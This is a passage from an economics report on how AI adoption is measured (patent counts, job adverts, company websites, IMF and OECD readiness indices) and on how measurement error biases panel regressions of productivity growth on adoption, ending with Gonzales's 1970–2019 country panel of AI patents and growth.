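| WIPO's codes and keywords | 158,652 | 15% | 23,800 |
| USPTO's classifier | 595,047 | 10% | 59,500 |

The largest count is almost eight times the smallest, and all four leave out inventions that Japanese firms patented only in Japan. Gonzales, who searched a worldwide database, found 365,409 Japanese AI patents between 1970 and 2019, 41% more than the 259,844 for the US. At the US office, Japan had between 11% and 23% as many AI patents as the US. The two sources also differ in period and search terms, but inventors' preference for their home office, which favours the home country in any single-office count, probably accounts for much of the reversal.

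### China's volume and the quality of its filings

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, counts 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, of which 74.2% were Chinese, up from under 20% about a decade earlier. The world total is uncertain, since *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), from the patent data company IFI CLAIMS, gives only 107,279 for 2025.

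Chinese AI patents receive fewer citations than their number would suggest. They received 29.8% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, while American patents received 51.9%. About 44% of Chinese AI patents remain uncited ten years after publication, compared with 19% of American ones. But inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, and citation habits differ between patent offices, so Stanford HAI warns against treating citations as a direct measure of impact.

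Research that Gonzales cites attributes the surge in Chinese patenting to patent subsidies, research spending and foreign investment. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) notes that applicants file a high proportion of Chinese AI patents only in China. It suggests this may be because Chinese researchers care most about their home market.

Fang and colleagues give a more favourable picture. They estimated the value of patents from how a company's share price moves when the patent office discloses them, and found that in both countries investors value AI patents more than other patents. Their method works only for listed companies, though, and universities and state-owned firms hold many of China's AI patents.

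Fang and colleagues count only invention patents, the most substantial kind in China, and find that 5.4 million were granted across all fields between 2010 and 2023. Gonzales's total for China up to 2019 is 32.3 million patents, about six times as many, but it probably includes applications and lesser types of patent.

Chinese patenting could easily distort a panel. The surge in patents is mostly Chinese, so year fixed effects cannot remove it, and the effect of subsidies would show up in a regression as a leap in AI technology. Researchers should at least check whether their results hold without China.

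### Making AI and using it

A patent shows that someone has made new AI technology, but not who uses it. Most firms that use AI buy it and have nothing to patent, and a firm can patent a method it never uses. Parteka and Kordalska say they study the "production effect" of AI, as distinct from the effect of adoption, which other economists have measured through robot installations or trade in advanced machinery. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, however, uses patent applications to measure what it calls "AI technology adoption".

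Patents probably also miss much of what Castellacci calls co-invention, in which a firm finds a new use for technology it did not develop. For example, KPMG applied a purchased assistant to its own archive.

Some countries use AI widely but patent little. The table compares Stanford HAI's patent rates with either Microsoft's AI User Share for the first quarter of 2026 or the EU enterprise survey for 2025.

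| Country | AI patents granted per 100,000 people, 2024 | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 14.31 | 37.1% of working-age people |
| Singapore | 1.31 | 63% of working-age people |
| France | 0.62 | 47.8% of working-age people |
| Germany | 1.30 | 26% of firms |
| Sweden | 0.70 | Over 35% of firms |
| Finland | 0.67 | Over 35% of firms |
| Denmark | 0.32 | 42.0% of firms |

South Korea has 11 times as many patents per head as Singapore, but a much smaller share of its people use AI. Among the four countries with firm data, adoption is highest in Denmark, which has the fewest patents, and lowest in Germany, which has the most.

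The patent rates for European countries may be too low. One of Stanford HAI's charts lists the European Patent Office alongside countries, which suggests that Stanford HAI assigns some patents to the office rather than to a country. That would affect Germany, Sweden and Finland as well as Denmark, so it probably does not explain their order.

### Do patents capture know-how?

Patents could still be a useful sign of technical knowledge, which is how Gonzales treats them. Castellacci cites a long-standing argument that an organisation can use outside knowledge only if it has built up the ability to recognise and adapt it. On this view, a country whose engineers invent AI also has people who can choose a good system, connect it to a firm's data and notice when it fails.

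Know-how seems to matter for adoption. In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) find that, for firms in 15 OECD countries, education, ICT skills and existing digital technology are critical for using AI and other advanced technologies. These ordinary skills are spread across many firms, but patents come from a much narrower group. In Hötte and colleagues' data, between 68% and 84% of AI patents have links to computer manufacturing. According to Fang and colleagues, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon are among the few firms that dominate AI patenting in the US, but anyone in Denmark can subscribe to their products.

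Patents are a poor guide even to the number of AI specialists. Stanford HAI estimates that Switzerland has 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, the highest rate among the countries it compares, but Switzerland's patent rate of 0.21 is the lowest of the 15 it charts. Denmark has more AI specialists per head than Germany but only a quarter as many patents. Many of Denmark's AI patents concern wind power and other energy technology, so they reflect a national industry and have little to do with why so many Danish firms use AI.

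Changes over time do not support the argument any better. IFI CLAIMS reports that US grants of AI patents have fallen by about 7% since 2023, while US firms' use of AI in production more than doubled. Grants lag behind invention, so the fall partly reflects earlier years. South Korea's surge in ChatGPT use came with GPT-5, an American model. In both cases, AI use changed for reasons that had little to do with the country's recent patent output.

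Patents may therefore help explain which countries supply AI, but they are a weak proxy for adoption, especially in a panel, where only changes within countries count.

### Job adverts and company websites

Researchers also count online job adverts that ask for AI skills such as machine learning. The usual indicator is the share of all adverts in an industry, region or month that mention at least one skill from a list. Because each advert has a date, an employer and a place, researchers can use them to track changes by industry from well before official surveys began.

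The coverage of job-advert data depends on who advertises online. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, for example, uses data from Chinese platforms that mainly serve white-collar and professional occupations. If more employers start advertising online, the mix of jobs in the data changes, and the AI share of adverts can fall even though no firm has cut its AI hiring.

AI job adverts show demand for people who build or run AI systems. A firm that buys chatbot licences for 500 employees may never place such an advert, while a software company that seeks ten machine-learning engineers may sell everything they make to other firms. Adverts also measure new hiring, not the number of specialists already employed. If a bank hires a team in 2022 and nobody in 2023, its adverts stop even though its fraud detection system keeps running. Adding search terms such as "experience with ChatGPT" would help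 the indicator capture everyday use, but later figures would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

Researchers can also search the text of company websites for mentions of AI. This is cheap and covers small firms in any country where businesses have websites, and archived pages can provide data for earlier years. But companies write about what they sell and how they want customers to see them. A hotel that sets its room prices with AI has little reason to tell its guests, while a consultancy may promote AI services that its own staff barely use. A rise in mentions may also reflect only a fashion for the term. A researcher would have to read each page to tell whether a firm that mentions AI uses it, develops it or only sells advice about it.

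### Readiness indices

Governments and international organisations also publish AI indices, which the Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) describes as composite measures that track AI across several dimensions. A researcher who needs one number per country could be tempted to use one of two such indices.

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* describes how ready 174 economies were for AI in 2023. It covers digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. For each indicator *x*, the IMF rescales a country's value to lie between 0 and 1:

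$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

It then averages the indicators within each of the four areas and averages the four results. The indicators include fixed telephone lines, the reliability of the postal service, wage flexibility and the average import tariff. None of the indicators measures the use of AI, and only one concerns AI directly, a score for research on advanced technologies based on scientific publications and patents. It is one of six indicators in its area, so its weight in the index is about 4%.

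The IMF's AI Preparedness Index gives Singapore 0.80, Denmark 0.78, the US 0.77 and China 0.63, according to *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* (IndiaAI). Singapore and Denmark score almost the same, yet Microsoft's estimate of AI use in Singapore is about twice its estimate for Denmark. Some of that gap may come from errors in Microsoft's figures, but the example shows that preparedness and use can be only loosely related.

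The IMF advises against using its AI Preparedness Index to rank countries, because several indicators come from surveys of people's perceptions. In December 2024 it withdrew the scores of nine economies, including Taiwan, because it had too little data for them in one of the areas the index covers. The index has only one value per country, so in a panel regression the country constants absorb it completely. Researchers therefore cannot use it to track adoption, but they can use it to compare groups of countries, for example by testing whether the link between adoption and productivity is stronger in well-prepared ones.

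The OECD (2026) has a narrower aim with its OECD.AI Index, which assesses how far its member countries have put its recommendation on AI into practice. The index combines 28 AI-specific indicators and fills in missing values by estimation. According to the OECD, these cover five areas of government policy:

- investment in AI research and development
- conditions that help an AI sector to grow
- rules and governance
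- skills and preparation for changes in the labour market
- international cooperation

A country's score can therefore rise because its government funds more research or signs an international agreement, without any more firms using AI.

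## How errors in measured adoption distort panel estimates

Every indicator described so far measures adoption with error. In a regression of productivity growth on adoption, these errors can shrink the estimated slope β, inflate it or reverse its sign, depending on their form. Collecting more observations makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

### Random error and the reliability ratio

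Let *A*\* be the true adoption rate of an industry in one country, *A* the rate that a survey records, and *e* the error, or the difference between them. In the simplest case the error is random, with an average of zero and no connection to the true rate or anything else that affects growth. If we leave out the fixed effects for now, growth is *g* = β*A*\* + ε.

The slope from a regression of *g* on *A* equals the covariance of the two (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of *A* (the square of its standard deviation). In a large sample, it approaches

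$$\hat{\beta} \to \frac{\mathrm{cov}(g,A)}{\mathrm{var}(A)} = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{var}(A^*)}{\mathrm{var}(A^*)+\mathrm{var}(e)} = \beta\lambda$$

λ is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in recorded adoption that is true variation. It lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate is too close to zero. Measurement error spreads the recorded adoption rates over a wider range than the true rates without changing growth, so a line fitted through the recorded points is flatter.

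If true adoption rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, their variances are 100 and 9, so λ is 100/109, or about 0.92. A true β of 0.1 would then be estimated as about 0.092, slightly too low.

An error of about 3 points is realistic for a panel of industries. If the 157,000 firms in the 2025 EU enterprise survey were spread evenly over 27 countries and 24 industries, each industry in each country would have about 240 firms. At an adoption rate of 20%, the standard error due to chance would be 2.6 points, compared with half a point for a national rate based on about 5,800 firms. Random error is therefore a much bigger problem for studies that compare industries than for those that compare countries.

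Fixed effects raise the stakes, because they remove true variation and leave the random error behind. If *R*² is the share of the variance in recorded adoption that the constants explain, the reliability ratio of what remains is

$$\lambda' = 1 - \frac{1-\lambda}{1-R^2}$$

If country and industry constants explain 80% of the variance in the example, the reliability ratio falls from 0.92 to 0.59. The estimate therefore shrinks further as a researcher controls more thoroughly for other influences.

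The error also affects the other coefficients in the regression. Suppose well-educated countries adopt more AI and the researcher includes an accurate measure of education. The education coefficient then comes out too high, because it picks up part of the effect of adoption that the noisy rate misses. Random errors in productivity growth do less harm, because they make the estimate of β less precise without shifting it, as long as they are unrelated to adoption.

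### Fixed effects and differencing

Researchers with several years of data can remove the effects of lasting differences between country-industry pairs, either by giving each pair its own constant or by studying changes instead of levels. Griliches and Hausman showed in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, published in the 1980s, how these methods affect measurement error.

Let ρ be the correlation between true adoption rates *j* years apart. If the spread of rates is the same in both years, the true change has a variance of 2 var(*A*\*)(1 − ρ). With ρ close to 1, the countries and industries that lead today also led *j* years ago, so little true variation remains. The errors of the two years are independent and do not cancel, so the change contains an error variance of 2 var(*e*). The reliability ratio of the change is therefore

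$$\lambda_j = \frac{\mathrm{var}(A^*)(1-\rho_j)}{\mathrm{var}(A^*)(1-\rho_j)+\mathrm{var}(e)}$$

The same formula applies to a regression with a constant for each unit, if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs of years. The table again uses a spread of 10 points and an error of 3 points, with five yearly readings and a correlation that falls by 0.1 for each year between two readings.

| What the regression compares | Correlation of true rates | Reliability ratio | Estimate if β is 0.1 |
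|---|---|---|---|
| Levels in one year | – | 0.92 | 0.092 |
| Changes over one year | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| Levels, with a constant for each unit | 0.8 on average | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| Changes over four years (long difference) | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.082 |

Measurement error in adoption that shrinks the estimated slope by 8% in levels shrinks it by almost half in yearly changes. The long difference, which uses the change over several years, avoids most of this shrinkage because true adoption has had more time to change, while the error is no larger.

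Sampling error distorts estimates from the EU enterprise survey's national rates less than the table suggests, because the standard deviation of those rates across countries rose from 4.9 to 10.0 points between 2021 and 2025. If the rates in the two years correlate at 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of nearly 7 points, so a sampling error of half a point has little effect on the estimates.

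Griliches and Hausman tested the theory on data from 1,242 US manufacturing firms for 1972 to 1977. They regressed employment on output, both in logarithms, and standard theory implied a coefficient of at least 1. Firms hire for the output they expect, so actual output in a given year measures expected output with error. The coefficient was 0.97 across all firms and years, 0.64 with a constant for each firm, 0.48 in yearly changes and 0.73 in the long difference. The last three methods remove lasting differences between firms, and their estimates fall in the same order as in the table.

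A falling coefficient is therefore hard to interpret. Griliches and Hausman distinguish two biases in data like these, an upward one that usually comes from lasting differences between firms and a downward one from measurement error. Fixed effects remove the upward bias and strengthen the downward one. If the slope on AI adoption drops to near zero after a researcher adds fixed effects, the original slope may have reflected good management, or the remaining variation in adoption may be mostly measurement error.

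Economists who study education have faced the same problem. Two datasets on average years of schooling, one by Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee and the other by George Kyriacou, correlate at 0.86 across 68 countries in 1985, but their figures for the change between 1965 and 1985 correlate at only 0.34. Cross-country studies had found no link between increases in schooling and economic growth, although people with more schooling clearly earn more. Lindahl and Krueger (2001), in *Education for Growth*, attribute this contradiction to the high rate of error in measured changes. De la Fuente and Doménech (2006), in *Human Capital in Growth Regressions*, compared several schooling datasets and found that the better the data, the larger and more significant the coefficient on schooling.

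AI adoption has been changing much faster than schooling ever did. This helps panel estimates, because measurement error is smaller relative to the true changes.

### When errors persist

Measurement errors distort panel estimates less when they persist from year to year. Griliches and Hausman show that if *r* is the correlation between errors *j* years apart, var(*e*) in the formula above becomes var(*e*)(1 − *r*). An error that never changes has an *r* of 1 and drops out of the changes. With an *r* of 0.5, the reliability of yearly changes in the example rises from 0.53 to 0.69.

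Persistent errors can also make a short difference more reliable than a long one. Suppose the error has a correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next and zero over four years. The reliability ratio is then 0.92 for yearly changes and 0.82 for the long difference. Researchers therefore need to know what causes the errors. Sampling error in a survey is mostly new each year, at least where the statistical office draws a new sample. How a country's respondents understand the word "AI" probably changes slowly.

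### Wrong answers to yes-or-no questions

In firm-level data, adoption is usually recorded as a yes or a no, so the error depends on the true value: a misclassified adopter is always recorded too low, and a misclassified non-adopter too high. Aigner (1973), in *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*, showed that such errors also shrink the estimated slope if they are unrelated to the outcome.

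The size of the loss depends on how many firms are on the wrong side of the comparison. As Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, writes Aigner's result, the slope shrinks by the factor

$$1 - \text{share of non-adopters among recorded adopters} - \text{share of adopters among recorded non-adopters}$$

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 200 use AI. Adopters grow by 3% a year and non-adopters by 1%, so the true gap is 2 percentage points. A survey misclassifies 30% of the adopters as non-adopters and 5% of the non-adopters as adopters.

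| | True adopters | True non-adopters | Total | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as adopters | 140 | 40 | 180 | 2.56% |
| Recorded as non-adopters | 60 | 760 | 820 | 1.15% |

Of the recorded adopters, 22% do not use AI, and 7% of the recorded non-adopters do. These errors shrink the measured gap between the two groups to about 0.70 of its true size, from 2 points to 1.4.

The same error rates distort estimates far more when adoption is rare. If only 40 of the 1,000 firms use AI, the survey correctly records 28 of them as adopters but also counts 48 firms that do not use it. Most recorded adopters are then non-users, and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.7. In early 2025, 4% of EU firms used AI in production, so firm data on production use are especially vulnerable to this distortion.

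Changes in a yes-or-no variable are even less reliable. Suppose 200 of the firms use AI in both of two years, 20 start in the second year, and the survey's errors in one year are independent of those in the other. The survey would then record 92 firms as new adopters, of which only 13 are genuine. A regression on changes would estimate an effect of about 0.15 points when the true effect is 2 points. The distortion is probably smaller in real surveys, because a firm that gives a wrong answer once is likely to repeat it.

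### Errors related to the outcome

Aigner's factor no longer holds if the adopters that a survey misses differ from the ones it finds. If the 60 missed adopters in the table grow by 4% a year and the other 140 by 2.6%, adopters still average 3%, but the measured gap falls from 1.4 points to 1.0. If the missed adopters instead grow by 2% and the average stays at 3%, the measured gap rises to 1.8 points.

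Farahat gives a real example from a regression of pay on remote work, in which a language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. Almost all the adverts it labelled as remote really were, so checking only those labels would not have revealed a problem. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs it had found. It tended to miss remote work in long adverts, which are often for better-paid positions. The estimated pay premium for remote work was therefore about 9% instead of 15%. In 200 resampled datasets of the same size, the 95% confidence interval never contained the correct value.

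Economists who identify AI adopters from job adverts or company websites face the same risk. A successful hotel that sets its prices with AI but doesn't mention it there is counted as a non-adopter and raises that group's average growth. Farahat recommends having readers who cannot see the outcome check a sample of the units labelled "no" as well as those labelled "yes".

### Why an instrument or a country average overstates the effect

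An instrument normally removes the attenuation that random error causes, but with yes-or-no data it tends to overestimate the effect. Suppose a grant scheme raises true adoption in some regions from 20% to 40% of firms. With the 2-point effect of the earlier example, average growth there rises by 0.4 points. The survey, with the same error rates as before, records a rise in adoption from 18% to 31%. An economist who uses the scheme as an instrument divides 0.4 by 0.13 and gets 3.1 points, about 50% more than the true effect.

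The cause is that recorded adoption moves by less than true adoption. If the survey records a share *a* of non-adopters as adopters and misses a share *m* of adopters, then

$$\text{recorded rate} = a + (1 - a - m) \times \text{true rate}$$

Here 1 − *a* − *m* is 0.65, so a 20-point difference in true adoption appears as 13 points, and the estimated effect is too large by a factor of 1/0.65.

Economists have therefore treated the ordinary regression estimate as a lower bound and the instrumental-variable estimate as an upper bound, here 1.4 and 3.1. Haider and Stephens (2020), in *Correcting for Misclassified Binary Regressors Using Instrumental Variables*, show that the upper bound fails if the instrument also changes the error rates. They linked the survey answers of 8,031 single Americans to tax records and compared who seemed to qualify for a hypothetical benefit with who actually did.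 When they replaced a low income limit with a much higher one, the share of qualifying people the survey wrongly excluded fell from 7.2% to 1.6%, while the share it wrongly included rose from 6.8% to 14.9%.

A grant scheme for AI could easily have such an effect, since firms that receive a subsidy for AI are unlikely to leave it out when they report their technology use. If the share of adopters missed in the supported regions fell from 30% to 10%, recorded adoption there would be 39%, and the estimate would be 1.9 points, slightly below the true value.

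The formula for the recorded rate also applies to countries and industries, because their adoption rates are averages of yes-or-no answers. If the two groups of regions were two countries, a regression of average growth on recorded adoption would again give 3.1. So if error rates are the same everywhere, the same wrong answers bias the estimate towards zero in a study of firms and away from zero in a study of countries.

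*Bias magnification in ecologic studies* (Webster, 2007), an epidemiology paper, gives an example with two groups of 1,000 people, in which exposure to a hazard raises the probability of illness by 70 percentage points. In one group 20% of people are exposed, and in the other 90%. If researchers misjudge the exposure of one person in five, the estimated effect is 31 points within the first group and 20 within the second. Comparing the two group averages gives an estimate of 117 points, which is impossible because a probability can't rise by more than 100 points.

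In a panel of industries, sampling error shrinks the slope and wrong answers inflate it. With a reliability ratio of 0.59 and the inflation factor of 1/0.65, the estimate would be 0.91 of the true β, which is nearly correct because the two errors happen to offset each other.

### Errors that depend on the country

When the error can be related to the true rate, or to the other causes of growth in ε, the slope approaches

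$$\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(A^*,A)}{\mathrm{var}(A)} + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon,e)}{\mathrm{var}(A)} + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon,A^*)}{\mathrm{var}(A)}$$

The fraction next to β replaces the reliability ratio and, unlike that ratio, can exceed 1. The term with cov(ε, *e*) is nonzero when over-reporting or under-reporting of AI use is correlated with unusually fast or slow growth. The last term reflects the omitted causes discussed at the end of this section, not measurement error.

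Microsoft's AI User Share blends in a global average for countries where few users consent to share data, which moves their measured adoption towards that average. The table applies this to two invented countries. One has 10% true adoption and 1% growth, and the other has 40% and 4%, so the true slope of growth on adoption is 0.1. The global average is 15% and receives half the weight in a country with low consent.

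| Countries with low consent | Recorded adoption | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% and 40% | 0.10 |
| Both | 12.5% and 27.5% | 0.20 |
| Only the high-adoption country | 10% and 27.5% | 0.17 |
| Only the low-adoption country | 12.5% and 40% | 0.11 |

Blending inflates the slope in every case because it shrinks the measured gap in adoption between the two countries but leaves the gap in growth unchanged. It can also reverse the slope's sign. If consent in the 40% country were only a tenth of the global rate, Microsoft would record 17.5% adoption there. That country would then appear to grow faster with less AI than a country with 25% adoption, 2.5% growth and full consent, and the slope would be −0.2.

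Some survey questions record only part of AI use. In Europe, the adoption rate for production use is roughly a fifth of the rate for any purpose, so a regression of growth on production use gives a slope about five times as large. This does no harm if the same measure is used throughout. Suppose 10 more points of any-purpose use go with 0.2 points of extra growth, a slope of 0.02. At an adoption rate of 20%, that implies 0.4 points of growth from AI. The slope on production use would be 0.1, which at a rate of 4% gives the same 0.4 points. But a reader who multiplies the production slope by the any-purpose rate gets 2 points. If adoption is measured in logarithms, both measures give the same slope, because a constant proportion between them becomes a constant that the fixed effects remove.

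When a survey changes its wording, year constants absorb the break in the series only if it moves every country by the same number of points. Suppose true adoption rises by 2 points in one country and 8 in another, and the second country's productivity growth picks up by 0.6 points more, so the slope of productivity growth on adoption is 0.1. If a longer list of technologies adds 1 point to the recorded rise in the first country and 4 in the second, the recorded changes are 3 and 12 points, and the slope falls to 0.067. If the list instead adds 3 points in the first country and 1 in the second, the slope rises to 0.15. A break that raised every rate by the same proportion would not affect a regression in logarithms, but no choice of units protects against both kinds of break. For a change that affects one country alone, such as the new BTOS question of November 2025, the researcher can add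 a separate constant for the US from that date. This removes the jump, but also any true US growth in adoption between the two wordings.

Recorded adoption rates may be more complete in rich or well-managed countries, where more respondents recognise AI. Suppose AI use rises from 10% to 30% in two countries, but respondents report 90% of it in the rich country and 60% in the poor one. Recorded adoption then rises by 18 points in the rich country and 12 in the poor one. Country fixed effects don't remove this difference, because the unreported amount grows with use. If the poor country's economy grows faster because it is catching up, the regression wrongly shows a negative effect of AI. If the rich country's economy grows faster because its firms are better managed, the regression wrongly shows a positive effect.

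### Using a second indicator

An economist who has two imperfect measures of the same thing can use one to correct the other. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be two indicators that both equal the true rate plus their own random error. If the two errors are independent, the covariance of the indicators contains only true variation, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(g,A_2)}{\mathrm{cov}(A_1,A_2)} = \frac{\beta\,\mathrm{var}(A^*)}{\mathrm{var}(A^*)} = \beta$$

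This amounts to using *A*₂ as an instrument for *A*₁. The second indicator can be in different units, such as the share of job adverts that mention AI, because its scale cancels. The corrected slope still depends on the scale of *A*₁, so if the question behind *A*₁ captures only a fifth of all use, the slope is five times too large.

When the errors in two adoption indicators are independent and equally large, the correlation between the indicators equals the reliability ratio of each. Bick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 across 33 countries between people's use of AI for work and firms' use. If those conditions held, both indicators would have a reliability ratio of 0.73. A regression on either would then shrink a true β of 0.1 to 0.073, and dividing the estimate by 0.73 would recover the true value.

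The correction is uncertain. With 33 countries, the true correlation between the two indicators could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.86, so the slope might need to be multiplied by as little as 1.2 or as much as 2. One indicator may also be more reliable than the other. The correlation equals the square root of the product of their reliability ratios, so a correlation of 0.73 is compatible with ratios of 0.9 and 0.59.

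The ratio also applies only to levels. If the errors are independent from year to year and true adoption has a year-to-year correlation of 0.9, a reliability of 0.73 in levels falls to 0.21 in yearly changes. If the correlation of true adoption over a longer interval is 0.6, the reliability of changes over that interval is 0.52. A researcher should therefore correlate the two indicators after taking the same differences and adding the same constants as in the regression.

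Shared errors make the indicators look more reliable than they are. The same national statistical office usually runs both the household and the enterprise survey, and a population that is slow to recognise AI will under-report it in both. Suppose that 60% of each indicator's variance is true variation, 13% is shared error and 27% is error specific to that indicator. The correlation between the two is still 0.73, but the reliability ratio is only 0.60. Using one as an instrument for the other recovers 82% of β.

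The opposite mistake is to treat two different quantities as two measurements of the same thing. The share of firms and the share of workers that use AI can differ because a few large employers adopt it first, even if both shares are measured without error. If both were exact and correlated at 0.73, a regression on the firm rate would already give the right slope for firms. Correcting for measurement error would then inflate that slope from 0.1 to 0.137.

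A third indicator allows a partial test. If the errors are independent, the reliability ratio of one indicator is the product of its correlations with the other two, divided by the correlation between those two. Bick and colleagues' own worker survey correlates at 0.99 with the firm survey and at 0.88 with the household survey, and the household and firm surveys correlate at 0.73. These correlations give reliability ratios of about 0.65 for the household survey, 0.82 for the firm survey and 1.19 for the worker survey. A reliability ratio cannot exceed 1. The worker survey's estimate probably does so because the correlations come from different groups of countries, one with only five members, but shared errors could also be the cause.

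### Bounds, several difference lengths and simulation

A researcher with only one indicator can still set limits on β. The ordinary regression of growth on adoption underestimates β. Regressing adoption on growth and inverting the slope overestimates it, because this method attributes all the scatter to error in measured adoption, including the scatter that comes from other causes of growth. If the measurement error is random, the true β lies between the two estimates.

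The interval is often too wide to be useful. Its upper limit is the ordinary slope divided by the share of the variation in growth that adoption explains, so if the slope is 0.05 and adoption explains 4% of the variation, β lies between 0.05 and 1.25. An assumption about the size of the error can narrow this range a great deal. If at least half the recorded variation in adoption is true, for example, β is no higher than 0.10.

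For yes-or-no data, Frazis and Loewenstein's *Estimating Linear Regressions with Mismeasured, Possibly Endogenous, Binary Explanatory Variables* derives bounds on the effect under fairly weak assumptions, and shows how to combine the bounds with instruments and test whether the two agree. *Mis-classified, Binary, Endogenous Regressors* proves that an ordinary instrument alone cannot determine the effect of such a variable. The researcher must also assume that the instrument is unrelated to the spread and skew of the remaining influences on the outcome, which is hard to defend for something as varied as AI adoption.

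With at least three years of data, Griliches and Hausman's formulas can also be run in reverse. Measurement error shrinks short differences more than long ones, so the gap between the two slopes shows how large the error is. The estimate of β is the difference between the two covariances divided by the difference between the two variances:

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(g_4,A_4)-\mathrm{cov}(g_1,A_1)}{\mathrm{var}(A_4)-\mathrm{var}(A_1)}$$

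Here *g* and *A* are the changes in the outcome and in recorded adoption, and the subscripts now give the number of years each change covers. In the first numerical example, the one-year change in recorded adoption has a variance of 38 and a covariance of 2 with the change in the outcome, so the slope is 0.053. The four-year change has a variance of 98 and a covariance of 8, so the slope is 0.082. The formula gives 6/60, which is the true slope of 0.1.

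The formula gives about 0.79 when applied to Griliches and Hausman's first and long differences for US manufacturers, still well below the expected 1. The measurement errors in their data were probably not independent from year to year. When they allowed for errors that last into the following year, most of their estimates rose.

The formula also assumes that adoption has the same effect over one year as over four. If gains from AI take several years to build up, as they seem to among listed US firms, the long difference has a larger slope even when adoption is measured without error. A researcher using the formula would then mistake the delay for measurement error and overstate β.

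Griliches and Hausman also use adoption levels in other years as instruments for the change in adoption between two years. In the EU enterprise survey, the 2021 and 2025 levels could serve as instruments for the change between 2023 and 2024. Measurement errors must again be independent over time. In addition, the 2025 level is a valid instrument only if growth in 2024 did not lead industries to buy more AI the following year, but it probably did.

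Researchers can also correct for error by simulation if they know its size. They add artificial noise to the adoption rates, repeat the regression, and use the change in the slope to estimate what it would be with no error. In the example in levels, the slope is 0.092 with the original error, 0.085 when the error variance doubles, and 0.079 when it triples. Extending a curve through these three points back to zero error gives 0.0997, almost the true 0.1. In yearly changes, where the error makes up nearly half the variance, the three slopes are 0.053, 0.036 and 0.027, and the curve gives only 0.078. The method is therefore less accurate when the error is large and correction matters most. Researchers can calculate the sampling error from the number of respondents, but they have no comparable figure for the error from a misunderstood question.

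### Omitted causes and reverse causation

All these remedies are meant to recover the slope that perfect adoption data would give. That slope is the effect of AI only if adoption is unrelated to the other causes of growth. In the general formula, perfect data would set *e* to zero but would not change cov(ε, *A*\*).

Correcting for measurement error can strengthen a false result. Suppose AI has no effect on growth, but well-managed industries both adopt it and grow faster, which would produce a slope of 0.05 if adoption were measured perfectly. With a reliability ratio of 0.73, the estimated slope is 0.037. Dividing by 0.73 restores it to 0.05, and the correction makes this false estimate look more credible. Using a second adoption indicator as an instrument has the same problem, because both indicators rise with good management.

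Averaging over countries can make the problem worse. In another of Webster's examples, exposure raises the risk of illness by 20 percentage points in each of two groups, but one group has a much higher risk to begin with. Pooling the individuals and ignoring the groups gives an estimate of 28 points, while comparing only the group averages gives 220. The bias in the second estimate is 25 times as large as in the first because exposure varies 25 times as much between individuals as between the two averages. Similarly, a country trait that slightly distorts a comparison of firms can dominate a comparison of countries. For example, Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between the AI User Share and GDP per head, so anything that makes rich countries grow differently from poor ones can look like an effect of AI.

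Reverse causation is also possible: an industry may adopt AI because it is growing, since rising sales give it money for new software and a reason to save on labour. A more accurate survey would measure adoption better but would not show which caused the other. Including the previous year's growth in the regression does not settle this either, and in a short panel with fixed effects it introduces another bias.

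## Country-level growth panels built on AI patents

Economists have used patent counts to test whether countries that invent more AI also grow faster. Gonzales's panel, the longest of these, covers 1970 to 2019 and shows a positive link. Parteka and Kordalska used similar data and concluded that AI patents play a negligible role in productivity growth. The two sets of estimates are close when expressed in the same units, however, and neither study can fully separate the effect of AI from the other traits of rich, inventive countries.

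### The 1970–2019 panel

Gonzales divided the fifty years into ten periods of five years. The outcome is a country's average yearly growth in real GDP per head in each period, in per cent, and AI patents per million people serve as the measure of AI. In simplified form, the regression is

$$g_{ct} = \beta \ln P_{ct} + \varphi\, g_{c,t-1} + \psi \ln y_{c,t-1} + \theta X_{ct} + \alpha_c + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

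*P* is the patent rate, *g* is growth and *y* is GDP per head. The regression includes the previous period's income because poorer countries tend to catch up, and the previous period's growth because booms may last. *X* stands for population growth, growth in investment, government spending and education, trade as a share of GDP, and inflation.

Gonzales estimated β in four ways. The pooled regression leaves out the country constants α, and the fixed-effects regression includes them. Anderson–Hsiao and the generalised method of moments (GMM) remove the constants by taking changes over time, then use earlier values of the variables as instruments. An asterisk in the table marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level.

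| Sample | Countries | Pooled | Fixed effects | Anderson–Hsiao | GMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 122 | 0.178* | 0.264* | 0.246* | 0.275 |
| Advanced economies | 53 | 0.223* | 0.367* | 0.354* | 0.299* |
| Less advanced economies | 83 | 0.031 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.265 |
| 1970–94 only | 61 | 0.113 | 0.151 | 0.142 | −0.186 |
| 1995–2019 only | 120 | 0.124 | 0.207* | 0.256* | 0.741* |

Gonzales defines advanced economies as those with GDP per head above $10,000, and countries that crossed this line count in both groups. Gonzales concludes that AI has a more robust effect in advanced economies, which have the infrastructure and skills to use it.

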